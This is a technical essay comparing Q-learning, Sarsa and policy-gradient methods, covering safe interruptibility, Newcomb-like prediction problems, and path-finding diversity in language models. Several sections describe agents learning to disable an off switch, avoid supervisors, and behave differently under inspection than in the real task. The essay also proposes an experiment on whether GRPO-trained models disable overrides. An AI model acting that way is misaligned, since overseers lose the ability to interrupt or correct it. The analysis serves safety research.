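Q-learning and policy gradients could learn different behaviour from the same rewards, even if they performed equally well. The difference is clearest when an agent doesn't simply carry out the action it ranks highest. Exploration makes it take random actions, a supervisor may override it, and other people or programs may predict its action and respond in advance.

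### An agent's own mistakes

If "down" in state B of the two-state task gave a reward of −10 instead of 0, the best plan would still be "right, up", with a return of 2.7 compared with 1 for "left". But for an agent that chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability in B, that state would be worth (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, so "right" would be worth 0.9 × −3.5 = −3.15.

REINFORCE starts by learning to avoid B. With equal probabilities and a step size of 0.1, the average episode changes the gap between the preferences for "right" and "left" by −0.2075, compared with +0.0175 in the original task. But when the agent does visit B, it learns to go up there, and once it does so more than about 85 per cent of the time, "right" becomes the better choice. If every update equalled its average, the probability of "right" would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 over nine episodes and then climb. Real updates are much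 noisier. A single "right, down" episode at the start cuts the probability of "right" to 0.29, and after a few of them the agent may visit B so rarely that it takes a long time to learn that "right" is now the better choice.

Q-learning's estimate for "right" moves towards 2.7 from the start, because its target ignores the bad forecast for "down". If the agent keeps exploring heavily, this overestimates the return it will get. With ε at 0.4, an agent that ranks "up" first still goes down in 20 per cent of its visits to B, so "right" is worth only 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10) = 0.36. Sarsa learns this lower value, because its target uses the action the agent actually takes next, and it goes left while the Q-learner still goes right. Sarsa's policy is better until the exploration stops, after which Q-learning's is better. With ε at 0.1, both go right, because "right" is worth about 2.1 even though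 the agent occasionally goes down.

The standard demonstration of this difference is a task called cliff walking. The agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge. Under the rules in UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the cliff's edge. Sarsa learns a longer path well away from the cliff and collects more reward per episode during training.

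A rough calculation shows why. In the usual layout the agent passes ten squares of cliff, and with ε at 0.1 each step along the edge carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a random move over it. The agent therefore has about a 22 per cent chance of falling and loses more than 20 points on average, while the detour along the far side takes only four extra steps. A textbook section, *On-Policy Learning*, gives the more practical example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The best route may pass close to the stairs, but that is dangerous for a robot that still makes random moves.

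REINFORCE should behave more like Sarsa here, since its returns include every fall that its own random actions cause. However, Sarsa's exploration rate is a fixed setting, whereas training adjusts how randomly a policy-gradient agent acts. The agent can learn to act almost deterministically at the edge, where a random move can cause a fall, and the short path then becomes the better one.

### Overrides by a supervisor

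It is usually sensible for an agent to allow for its own mistakes, but allowing for a supervisor's interventions is less desirable because the agent may learn to avoid the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going outside therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although its owners want it to fetch boxes.

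Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if, even after repeated interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Such an agent does not try to avoid or seek interruptions.

They proved that Q-learning has this property. Suppose a supervisor forces the agent down in half of its visits to B, in the version of the task where "down" gives a reward of −10. An agent that always tries to go up then gets an average of −3.5 from B, and more practice won't improve that. The Q-learner updates its forecast for "down" when the supervisor intervenes, and otherwise updates its forecast for "up", which approaches 3. The target for "right" uses the larger of these two forecasts, so the forecast for "right" still approaches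 2.7, as it would without the supervisor.

One condition of the proof is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the supervisor always intervenes in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore cap the probability of an interruption and raise the cap towards 1 slowly enough for exploration to continue. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. It also uses a cap to allow exploration, and raises it because people want agents that eventually respond to every interruption.

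Neither Sarsa nor an agent that maximises the reward it collects is safely interruptible. Sarsa fails because its target contains the action that the supervisor forced, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small modification makes it safely interruptible. In one of their proofs, a reward-maximising agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a place where a supervisor may force it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving has a value of 2 and staying has a value of 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half the time, the value of moving falls below 1.75, and the agent always stays where it is.

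### One property, two opposite results

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalised this result to almost any kind of interference. Its modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task plus a function that gives the probability of each action actually happening, given the state and the agent's whole policy. It can describe a supervisor who blocks certain moves, a damaged motor, or errors introduced by compressing a network.

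They proved that Q-learning with a look-up table converges to the Q-values that are optimal for the task without the interference, provided the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often. As in the two-state example, this is because the interference changes which actions happen, and so which forecasts the agent updates, but not what each action leads to or the maximum in the target.

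What Sarsa learns depends on whether the "next action" in its target is the one actually executed or a fresh sample from the agent's own policy, a distinction that makes no difference in ordinary tasks. Langlois and Everitt call the first version empirical Sarsa and the second virtual Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa takes future interference into account, but in some tasks it cannot converge because no policy is the best response to its own forecasts.

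They tested these algorithms on two small grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of environments for studying safety problems. They also tested evolution strategies, which try random variations of a whole policy, score each by its total reward and move towards the better ones.

In the Off-Switch task, an agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A cell on the direct route has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps, but the agent can disable this mechanism by making a detour to press a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps for a return of 42 and the detour takes 12 steps for a return of 38. Half of the direct trips end in a freeze and a return of −100, so the direct route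 averages −29. An agent that counts the interrupted trips should therefore press the button. The designers want the agent to take the direct route without pressing it, which the agent should do if it ignores interruptions and compares only 42 with 38.

In the Whisky-Gold task, the agent can drink some whisky on its way to a pot of gold worth 50. The whisky adds 5 to its reward, but from then on 90 per cent of its actions are random. Here the designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the whisky. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid than the original, and biased the random moves away from the gold because an agent loses less reward by wandering in a small space.

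| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong. A Q-learning agent leaves the off switch alone because it predicts outcomes as if it will always be free to act. It drinks the whisky for the same reason, expecting to collect the extra 5 reward and then walk straight to the gold. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learn from what actually happens after each choice, so their agents avoid both drinking the whisky and being interrupted by the supervisor. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the supervisor's legitimate interference from the damage done by the whisky.

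Whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on whether the values it learns include the effects of that interference. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between algorithms to on-policy versus off-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interference.

Designers can partly control this by choosing which actions to record in the agent's experience. If the log contains the action the agent proposed instead of the one that was executed, Q-learning treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Recording proposed actions for the whisky and executed actions for the off switch would give the right behaviour in both tasks. This works only if the interference depends on just the state and the proposed action, so it fails for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. In an environment with such a supervisor, evolution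 strategies learned to behave differently under inspection than in the real task, while Q-learning ignored the supervisor and misbehaved in both.

### Where policy gradients fall

Langlois and Everitt did not test a policy-gradient method on either grid task, and evolution strategies are not a substitute for one. But the REINFORCE update is simple enough to derive what it should do. Write q(a | s) for the probability that action a actually happens in state s. It depends on the policy π and on the interference. The exact gradient of the expected return is the average, summed over the steps of an episode, of

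R ∇ log q(a | s)

whereas REINFORCE uses the average of

R ∇ log π(a | s)

In both formulas, R is the return the agent collected, so it includes the effects of every later override. REINFORCE is wrong only in the second factor, which omits how the interference depends on the policy. In a state where nobody interferes, q equals π, so the two formulas are identical.

In the two-state task with a supervisor in B, nobody interferes in A, so REINFORCE's choice there is correct in terms of reward. It learns that "right" is worth at most −3.15 and settles on "left", whereas Q-learning would go right. In B, where the supervisor interferes, REINFORCE's update has the correct direction but the wrong size. For example, if the policy's only parameter in B is the difference between its preferences for the two actions, and both actions are equally likely, the exact gradient is +1.625 in favour of "up".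 REINFORCE's average update is +4.125, because every forced "down" is counted as the agent's own mistake.

So we would expect REINFORCE to disable the off switch and avoid the whisky, as empirical Sarsa does. Recording proposed actions instead of executed ones wouldn't change this, because the low returns from being frozen would still discourage it from choosing the direct route. The same change reverses the result for Q-learning.

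Leike and colleagues ran experiments that partly check the derivation. They trained A2C, the actor-critic method compared earlier with soft Q-learning, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on each of their environments. A2C learned to press the button, as the derivation predicts. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, but only after a small code change made it learn from the move that the interruption forced rather than the one the agent had proposed.

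The whisky task has no A2C result because the whisky raises the agent's ε, and A2C doesn't explore with an ε-greedy rule. Leike and colleagues therefore considered the task meaningless for A2C and compared two targets within Rainbow instead. The agent drank the whisky when trained with the usual Q-learning target, but learned not to with a Sarsa target. This is stronger evidence than the contrast between A2C and Rainbow, which differ in much more than their targets. Leike and colleagues also mention that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its target includes three real rewards instead of one. The multi-step targets that helped Park and colleagues with long tasks therefore also make Q-learning less indifferent to interference, because the rewards in them come from actions that really happened.

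Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on one artificial problem with more complicated interference. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment reverses its preferences, so that the less probability the policy gives an action, the more likely that action is to happen. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE ended with probabilities of 0.51 for the first action and 0.49 for the second, and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all.

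Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of this to future work. Part of the explanation may be that baselines, which normally cancel out of the average update, stop doing so when the executed actions don't follow the policy's probabilities. In this problem, the average update leads to the first action every time without a baseline, and to a mixture of about two thirds and one third with the average reward as the baseline. Neither result matches the mixture they report, so the derivation is more reliable for overrides that come later in an episode than for ones that respond to the policy in the same step.

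### Environments that predict the policy

People also respond to what they expect an agent to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days go better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it. The reward for careful driving changes because the policy has changed, even though the manoeuvres are the same.

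The classic problem of this kind in philosophical decision theory is Newcomb's problem. A person can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields more than taking it alone, yet people whom the predictor expects to take only the opaque box end up richer.

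In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor responds to the probability p with which the agent takes one box. The large sum is 10 and the small one is 5, and the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. An agent's overall expected return is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, for a return of 10.

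A value-based agent can't learn that policy if it keeps exploring. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is a best action, given that the agent has that policy. They prove that if an agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest forecast, and its forecasts become accurate if its policy converges, then it can only converge to a ratifiable policy. If it converged to any other policy, the agent would keep taking an action that was worse than another. Its forecasts would come to reflect this and it would stop taking that action, so the policy would not have converged. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, for a return of 5.

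Bell and colleagues name policy gradients as a subject for further work, but with these payoffs the calculation is short. The agent again has one parameter, the gap between its preferences for one box and for both. The exact gradient of 5 + 5p with respect to this gap is 5p(1 − p), which is always positive. REINFORCE's average update is

p(1 − p) × [10p − (10p + 5)] = −5p(1 − p)

REINFORCE's average update has the same size as the exact gradient but the opposite sign. At p = 0.5, the exact gradient is +1.25 and the average update is −1.25. Training therefore moves the agent towards taking both boxes, and its average return falls from 7.5 to 5. A baseline makes no difference, because the agent's actions do follow its own probabilities here.

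The missing term comes from the predictor's response, since raising p also makes the opaque box more likely to be full. This adds 10p(1 − p), which is +2.5 at p = 0.5 and changes the total from −1.25 to +1.25. REINFORCE leaves out this term because it compares actions taken under one fixed policy. Evolution strategies should learn to take one box, because they compare whole policies and the predictor would treat each one differently. Q-learning and REINFORCE therefore lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, although they led to different behaviour in the off-switch task. Whether an agent accounts for how its surroundings react to it doesn't depend simply on whether it learns values or a policy.

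What the agents learn also depends on what the predictor predicts. If it foresees each individual choice with 90 per cent accuracy, instead of responding to the probability p, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. The box's contents then depend on the action itself, so Q-learning and REINFORCE would both learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise unpredictably while anyone with the source code can see its probabilities.

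The theorem need not hold for an agent that stops exploring. A greedy agent that starts by taking one box and never tries taking both receives 10 every time, so it keeps taking one box. The theorem still applies to REINFORCE, but the policy changes very slowly when it is almost certain to take one box. At p = 0.99, the average update is only −0.05. GRPO would often receive no signal at that probability, because there is a 96 per cent chance that all four answers in a group take one box and earn the same reward.

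*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores whole policies by their worst plausible outcome. With payoffs of 10 and 1, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. Its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this result shows that an agent can choose well by scoring policies, but not that it can learn to do so from reward.

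### When no action can settle

In some prediction problems, such as Death in Damascus, the ability to act at random matters most. Death will visit one of two cities tomorrow, and has chosen it by predicting where the agent will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent, and the agent earns 10 if they go to different cities. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flip a coin, which earns 5 on average.

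An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades away can't converge to any policy in this problem. If it mostly stays in Damascus, it mostly meets Death there, and its few visits to Aleppo go well. Its Q-value for Aleppo rises above its Q-value for Damascus, so it moves to Aleppo, Death follows, and the cycle repeats. A softmax agent, which turns its Q-values into probabilities of choosing each action, does better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agent reliably found this policy if they reduced its randomness slowly enough.

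Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax agents of this kind provably never settle. They conjecture that softmax agents also can't converge in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In their simulations, an ε-greedy agent moved from one favourite action to another in cycles that kept getting longer.

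REINFORCE has no trouble with Death in Damascus, at least on average. Its update is always exactly half of the true gradient, so it has the right direction and takes the agent to the coin flip. The three cases in which the derivation gives numbers compare as follows, with one parameter for the gap between the two preferences:

| Problem | Current policy | Exact gradient | REINFORCE's average update |
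|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor forces "down" half the time | "up" with probability 0.5 | +1.625 | +4.125 |
| Newcomb's problem | one box with probability 0.5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus with probability 0.6 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

An experiment by Leike and colleagues is consistent with the last row. An agent chose between two boxes, and an opponent estimated its next choice from its past ones and put the reward in the box it was least likely to open. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow used its exploration as a source of randomness, walking into a wall repeatedly until a random move took it to one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well early in training but poorly once ε had fallen to 0.01. In a second room, a friend put the reward in the box the agent was most likely to open, and both agents did well because they only had to be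 predictable.

### From tables to large networks

The theorem of Langlois and Everitt assumes a look-up table and endless exploration, but interference can prevent that exploration. If a supervisor forces "down" on every visit to B, the agent never sees what "up" leads to. A table then keeps its initial value for "up", while a network estimates the value from similar situations, possibly too high or too low. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee where supervision is strictest.

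Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume a table, so it applies to any network whose forecasts become accurate. Park and colleagues' experiments showed that large Q-networks often fail to meet this condition on long tasks. The direct evidence from neural networks comes from Leike and colleagues, who trained agents with two hidden layers of 100 units for a million steps on grid tasks. Their results match the tabular ones where the two overlap. The derivations for REINFORCE don't assume a table either, but in a large network an update for one state also changes the policy in others. The derivations therefore give only the direction in which training pushes a single choice, not the resulting behaviour.

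This suggests that PPO and GRPO would teach a language model to avoid interruptions that lower its reward during training. Leaving interrupted episodes out of the training data would prevent this in the Off-Switch task, because the direct route then scores 42 against 38. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if a supervisor steps in only when a gamble is going badly, the remaining data would make gambling look safe.

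A language model has also already learned from text about shutdowns, supervisors and Newcomb's problem, and this could easily affect its behaviour more than the learning rule does. An experiment could separate the two influences by training copies of one model with GRPO and with TBRM, Yuan and colleagues' method that treats logits as Q-values. TBRM suits this test because the relation it enforces holds at the penalised optimum for any sequence of actions, whoever chose them. If trained on the actions actually executed, TBRM should therefore ignore overrides as one-step Q-learning does, even though it uses the reward for a whole episode.

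*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* presents the grid tasks to agents as text and adds realistic counterparts, such as a database migration and a deployment pipeline, which would suit this experiment. A supervisor would override some of the model's moves in half of the training episodes. The record would show the forced moves as ordinary ones, since a visible notice would let the model treat an interruption as a separate situation. A third copy of the model would train without interruptions, to show what it does because of its pretraining alone. The experiment would measure how often each copy disables the override in scenarios it hasn't seen. If the GRPO copy disables it much more often than the other two, the tabular results carry over. If all three behave alike, the starting model matters more than the learning rule.

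Newcomb's problem needs a different set-up because both update rules should fail on it. Before each episode, the environment would sample the current model many times on the same prompt, then fill the opaque box with a probability equal to the share of answers that take only that box. If the model starts out taking one box about half the time, both GRPO and TBRM should gradually shift it towards taking both boxes, and its average reward should fall. If it instead became more likely to take one box, neither update rule would explain the change.

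## Planning as path-finding: what each method teaches a language model

Newcomb's problem and the off-switch task involve one or two decisions, whereas a plan needs a sequence of good ones. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared Q-learning and policy gradients on small language models that had to find paths through a graph. They found that policy gradients narrowed the model to a single path for each problem, while Q-learning preserved several. They used different rewards for the two methods, though, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference.

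### The task

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Many planning problems can be represented as graphs, where each node is a situation and each edge is an action that leads from one situation to another. Wang and colleagues gave every node its own token. Each training text gives the start and the target, then a path between them, so the path from *s* through *a* to *t* is written "s t s a t". At test time, the model gets the first two tokens and has to write the rest.

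The main graph had 100 nodes and one-way edges, and each possible edge existed with probability 0.15. The model was a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, with only one layer and one attention head. Training used about 20 per cent of the pairs of a start node and a reachable target node, and testing used the rest. The model first learned to imitate ten random paths for each training pair. Wang and colleagues then continued its training with more imitation, policy gradients or Q-learning.

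A smaller graph is enough to follow the results. Suppose edges lead from s to a, b and c. Both a and b lead to t, but c leads only to d, a dead end. Another node, e, leads to t, but s has no edge to e. There are two correct paths from s to t, one through a and one through b.

Most of the proofs assume that the model chooses its next node using only the target and the current node. This was a reasonable approximation for the trained networks. After Q-learning, the model placed more than 95 per cent of its attention on the target.

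### Imitation and policy gradients

Wang and colleagues prove that imitation training reproduces the frequencies in its data. If seven of the ten training paths from s to t go through a and three go through b, the ideal imitator goes to a with probability 0.7. If no training example pairs a particular current node with a particular target, every output is equally good for the imitation objective, even where two known paths could be joined to give the answer. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* finds that a model trained to imitate only shortest paths doesn't learn to backtrack efficiently, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches it to.

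The policy-gradient model received a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other. Without a KL penalty, this makes REINFORCE equivalent to imitating the model's own correct paths, because it multiplies each path's update by the reward, so incorrect paths have no effect. Its advantage over ordinary imitation comes from exploration, since the model sometimes finds correct paths that the original data didn't include. In the experiments, policy gradients raised accuracy on the test pairs, while further imitation of the original paths lowered it.

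The policy-gradient model also reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs. But over 100 attempts at each pair, it produced fewer and fewer different correct paths, even after it had stopped making mistakes, until it produced only one path per pair. Its accuracy on the test pairs declined as this diversity disappeared.

A model that makes no mistakes can still lose diversity by chance. Suppose it goes from s to a or b with equal probability, and the step size is 0.1. If it chooses a, the reward of 1 raises that probability to 0.525. Choosing b has the opposite effect, so the average change in the preferences is zero. But over many updates the gap between the two preferences drifts, and a large gap in either direction gives one path nearly all the probability. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the policy's distance from an even split never shrinks.

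This proof covers a policy gradient with no baseline. With the average reward as a baseline, as in GRPO, the drift stops once every path earns a reward of 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that GRPO would keep losing diversity after reaching perfect accuracy.

GRPO and other methods with a baseline can still lose diversity before that point. Suppose a model picks the correct moves *a* and *b* with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a single wrong move with probability 0.6. The average REINFORCE update, which a baseline doesn't change, raises the preference for each correct move in proportion to its current probability, so *a* gains three times as much as *b*. If the model follows this average in small steps until it is right 99 per cent of the time, it picks *a* about 95 per cent of the time and *b* only 4 per cent.

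A KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model near its starting policy. If a and b are equally likely to lead to a correct path, they keep their original ratio of three to one at the penalised optimum. Wrong moves also keep some of their probability. Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties gave more varied paths but lower training accuracy. In another experiment, where the imitation stage left out some of the reinforcement-learning pairs, a weak penalty of 0.0001 best balanced learning these new pairs with remembering old ones.

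### Q-learning with outcome and process reward

For Q-learning, Wang and colleagues treated the model's logits as Q-values and trained them with the usual one-step targets, without discounting. They tried an outcome reward and a process reward. The outcome reward was 1 when the model reached the target node by a fully valid path, and 0 otherwise. The process reward gave 1 for reaching the target node by any route, and −1 for each move between nodes not joined by an edge.

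With the outcome reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs, because an illegal jump brings no immediate penalty. The forecast for a move to any node other than the target is trained to equal the best forecast at that node. Since the model can jump from d to a, the best forecast at d must be at least as high as the best forecast at a. The same argument works in reverse, so the two are equal, and so are the best forecasts at all other nodes before the target. Every move to a node other than the target therefore ends up with the same logit, and the logits don't show which nodes are connected by edges.

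This argument depends on the assumption that the model ignores the path so far, and so can't predict that an earlier illegal jump has already ruined it. A network that used the earlier moves could predict a reward of 0 after any illegal jump, which would make the outcome reward informative. Training on each path's final reward, without bootstrapping, would also help, because a path with an illegal jump always earns 0. TBRM successfully trained much larger language models with only a reward for each complete answer, so this failure doesn't extend to every method that treats logits as Q-values.

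The process reward solves the problem by penalising each illegal jump immediately. For moves from s with t as the target, the logits approach these values:

| Next node | Edge from s? | Can reach t? | Immediate reward | Best later forecast | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | no | yes | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | no | no | −1 | 0 | −1 |

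A move straight to the target gets a logit of 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. Picking the largest logit therefore gives a valid move whenever there is one.

Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified transformer in which each logit is the sum of two learned numbers. One depends on the current node and the next node, and comes to represent whether an edge joins them. The other depends on the target and the next node, and comes to represent whether the target is reachable from there. This explains how the model can find a path from a start s to a target t when that pair was not in its training data. It can learn the edges out of s from paths to other targets, learn which nodes lead to t from paths with other starts, and combine the two.

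The proofs assume that training keeps trying every move, but they also cover off-policy data. Consistent with this, Q-learning in the experiments was about as accurate when trained on paths generated by the original imitation model as when trained on fresh paths. With the process reward, Q-learning matched the policy gradient's training accuracy, did much better on the test pairs and preserved more diversity.

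Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and each arrangement became a node. Imitation missed some of the rarer edges, policy gradients recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all. Every pair of arrangements was in the training data, and the researchers measured only how well the weights represented the edges, not how often the plans worked. The model also saw one token per arrangement instead of a description in words, so this was more a second graph experiment than a test of planning in natural language.

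### Is the learning rule responsible?

The study leaves out the comparison that would best separate the learning rule from the reward:

| | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 100% training accuracy, but one path per pair | Not tested |
| Q-learning | Near-zero accuracy | Similar training accuracy, better test accuracy, more varied paths |

The policy gradient did better in the only comparison where both methods had the same reward. The successful Q-learner got much more information from its process reward. If one move in a path of six was illegal, the process reward showed which one, whereas the outcome reward was zero for the whole path. Knowing which edges exist helps with every target, so this information could explain much of the Q-learner's advantage on new pairs.

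Process reward should help policy gradients too. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove that training with an outcome reward is an inefficient way to learn answers that the starting model gives negligible probability. Feedback on individual tokens overcomes this problem. In the path-finding task, a policy gradient with process reward and a good baseline would also stop drifting once all its moves were correct.

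One remaining difference would be that Q-learning moves the logits for a and b towards 1 even if the starting model strongly prefers a, so it can restore diversity that the model had lost. A policy gradient with a baseline doesn't push two correct moves towards equal probability, so the model keeps whatever preference it has when learning stops.

Equal logits produce varied paths only if the model samples its moves. A greedy model that always breaks ties the same way produces only one path for each pair of start and end points. For a model that samples, the result depends on the temperature, the number by which the logits are divided before the softmax. Suppose five valid moves have a logit of 1 and 95 other moves have a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a valid move only about 13 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it picks one 99.9 per cent of the time and still chooses evenly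 among the five.

A low temperature also magnifies errors in the forecasts. If two valid moves should both have a logit of 1 but the model gives one of them 0.8, it picks the other 7.4 times as often at a temperature of 0.1. Wang and colleagues compared diversity and accuracy over a range of temperatures, so their result doesn't depend on a single setting, but it does depend on every correct path having the same value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move that leads to the target five steps later than another would have a logit of 0.59 instead of 1, and the model would choose it about one sixtieth as often at the same temperature.

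Q-learning also learned more slowly in the experiment with pairs that were missing from the imitation stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's many failures on these pairs may have disrupted Q-learning's training. The paths in the main graph were generally short, so the study provides little evidence about the errors that build up when Q-learning bootstraps over long tasks.

### Entropy in personalisation tasks

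Earlier experiments without language models found a similar difference between the two families. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) compared the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO with DQN. The agents labelled images, recommended songs and products, or suggested behaviour to simulated users. Each decision was a separate episode with its own reward, so the Q-learners had no later state's value to bootstrap from. The policy-based agents tended to favour a few actions during training, while DQN used a wider range.

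The simplest experiment shows how this can happen. Two agents with a single layer of weights learned to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. For most of its training, the policy-gradient agent almost never chose the labels 2, 7 and 8, although it still learned the task about as quickly as the Q-learner. When it correctly labelled an image as a 3, the update raised the output for "3" and lowered the outputs for all other digits. Because pixel values are never negative, the update had the same effect on other images. An incorrect guess changed nothing. The Q-learner adjusted only the output for the label it had chosen, and lowered it if the predicted reward had been too high.

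The policy-gradient agent in that experiment had no baseline, but A2C and PPO do, so a missing baseline can't explain all the results. Dereventsov and colleagues also deliberately left out the kind of entropy bonus that A3C uses so they could study the basic algorithms, which makes the results less representative of ordinary practice.

They also measured a different kind of diversity from Wang and colleagues, who counted different answers to the same path-finding problem. Their "batch-entropy" is the entropy of the agent's average policy over all users, so an agent scores highly if it recommends different songs to different users, even if it always recommends the same song to any one user. The older study therefore supports the idea that the learning rule affects how widely an agent explores, but not the claim that a trained Q-learner will find several solutions to one problem.

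### Diversity collapse in large language models

Researchers usually measure the loss of diversity in large models with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Reinforcement learning often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@k when k is large, because the model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops solving others.

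*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass through the data. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success rate p is about 0.125 and Pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't improve Pass@256, but they still concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

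Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that the model learned to solve a non-trivial fraction of the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. It also lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 rose above its starting level on difficult benchmarks. These updates contain no correct answers to reinforce, so they only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

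Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no successes and skips those with many. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, REINFORCE lowered the model's Pass@256 from 78.5 per cent to 68.7, while gating kept it at 78.5. However, gating had a lower Pass@1 than GRPO, at 37.1 per cent compared with 39.6. Stopping training after five passes also recovered some of the lost Pass@256 on the harder benchmarks. All these experiments used models of about the same size and one training set.

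Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, give another explanation. Correct answers that are already common are more likely to appear in the training samples and therefore to be reinforced. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 0.3 has a 94 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 0.001 has less than a 1 per cent chance.

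Gai and colleagues name a second cause, which is that reinforcement adds more probability to common answers than to rare ones. This seems less important in their model, which includes a KL penalty. If all correct answers are known, the penalised optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Two answers at 0.3 and 0.1 might rise to 0.675 and 0.225, so the first gains more but the ratio stays three to one. In that model, the loss of diversity among correct answers must come from the ones that training never samples.

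Other explanations concern the details of training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from PPO's clipping and from the model's architecture. It also proposes another bias, in which random variation accumulates over long training and distorts the distribution the model is learning. This distortion resembles the drift in the path-finding study.

### Remedies

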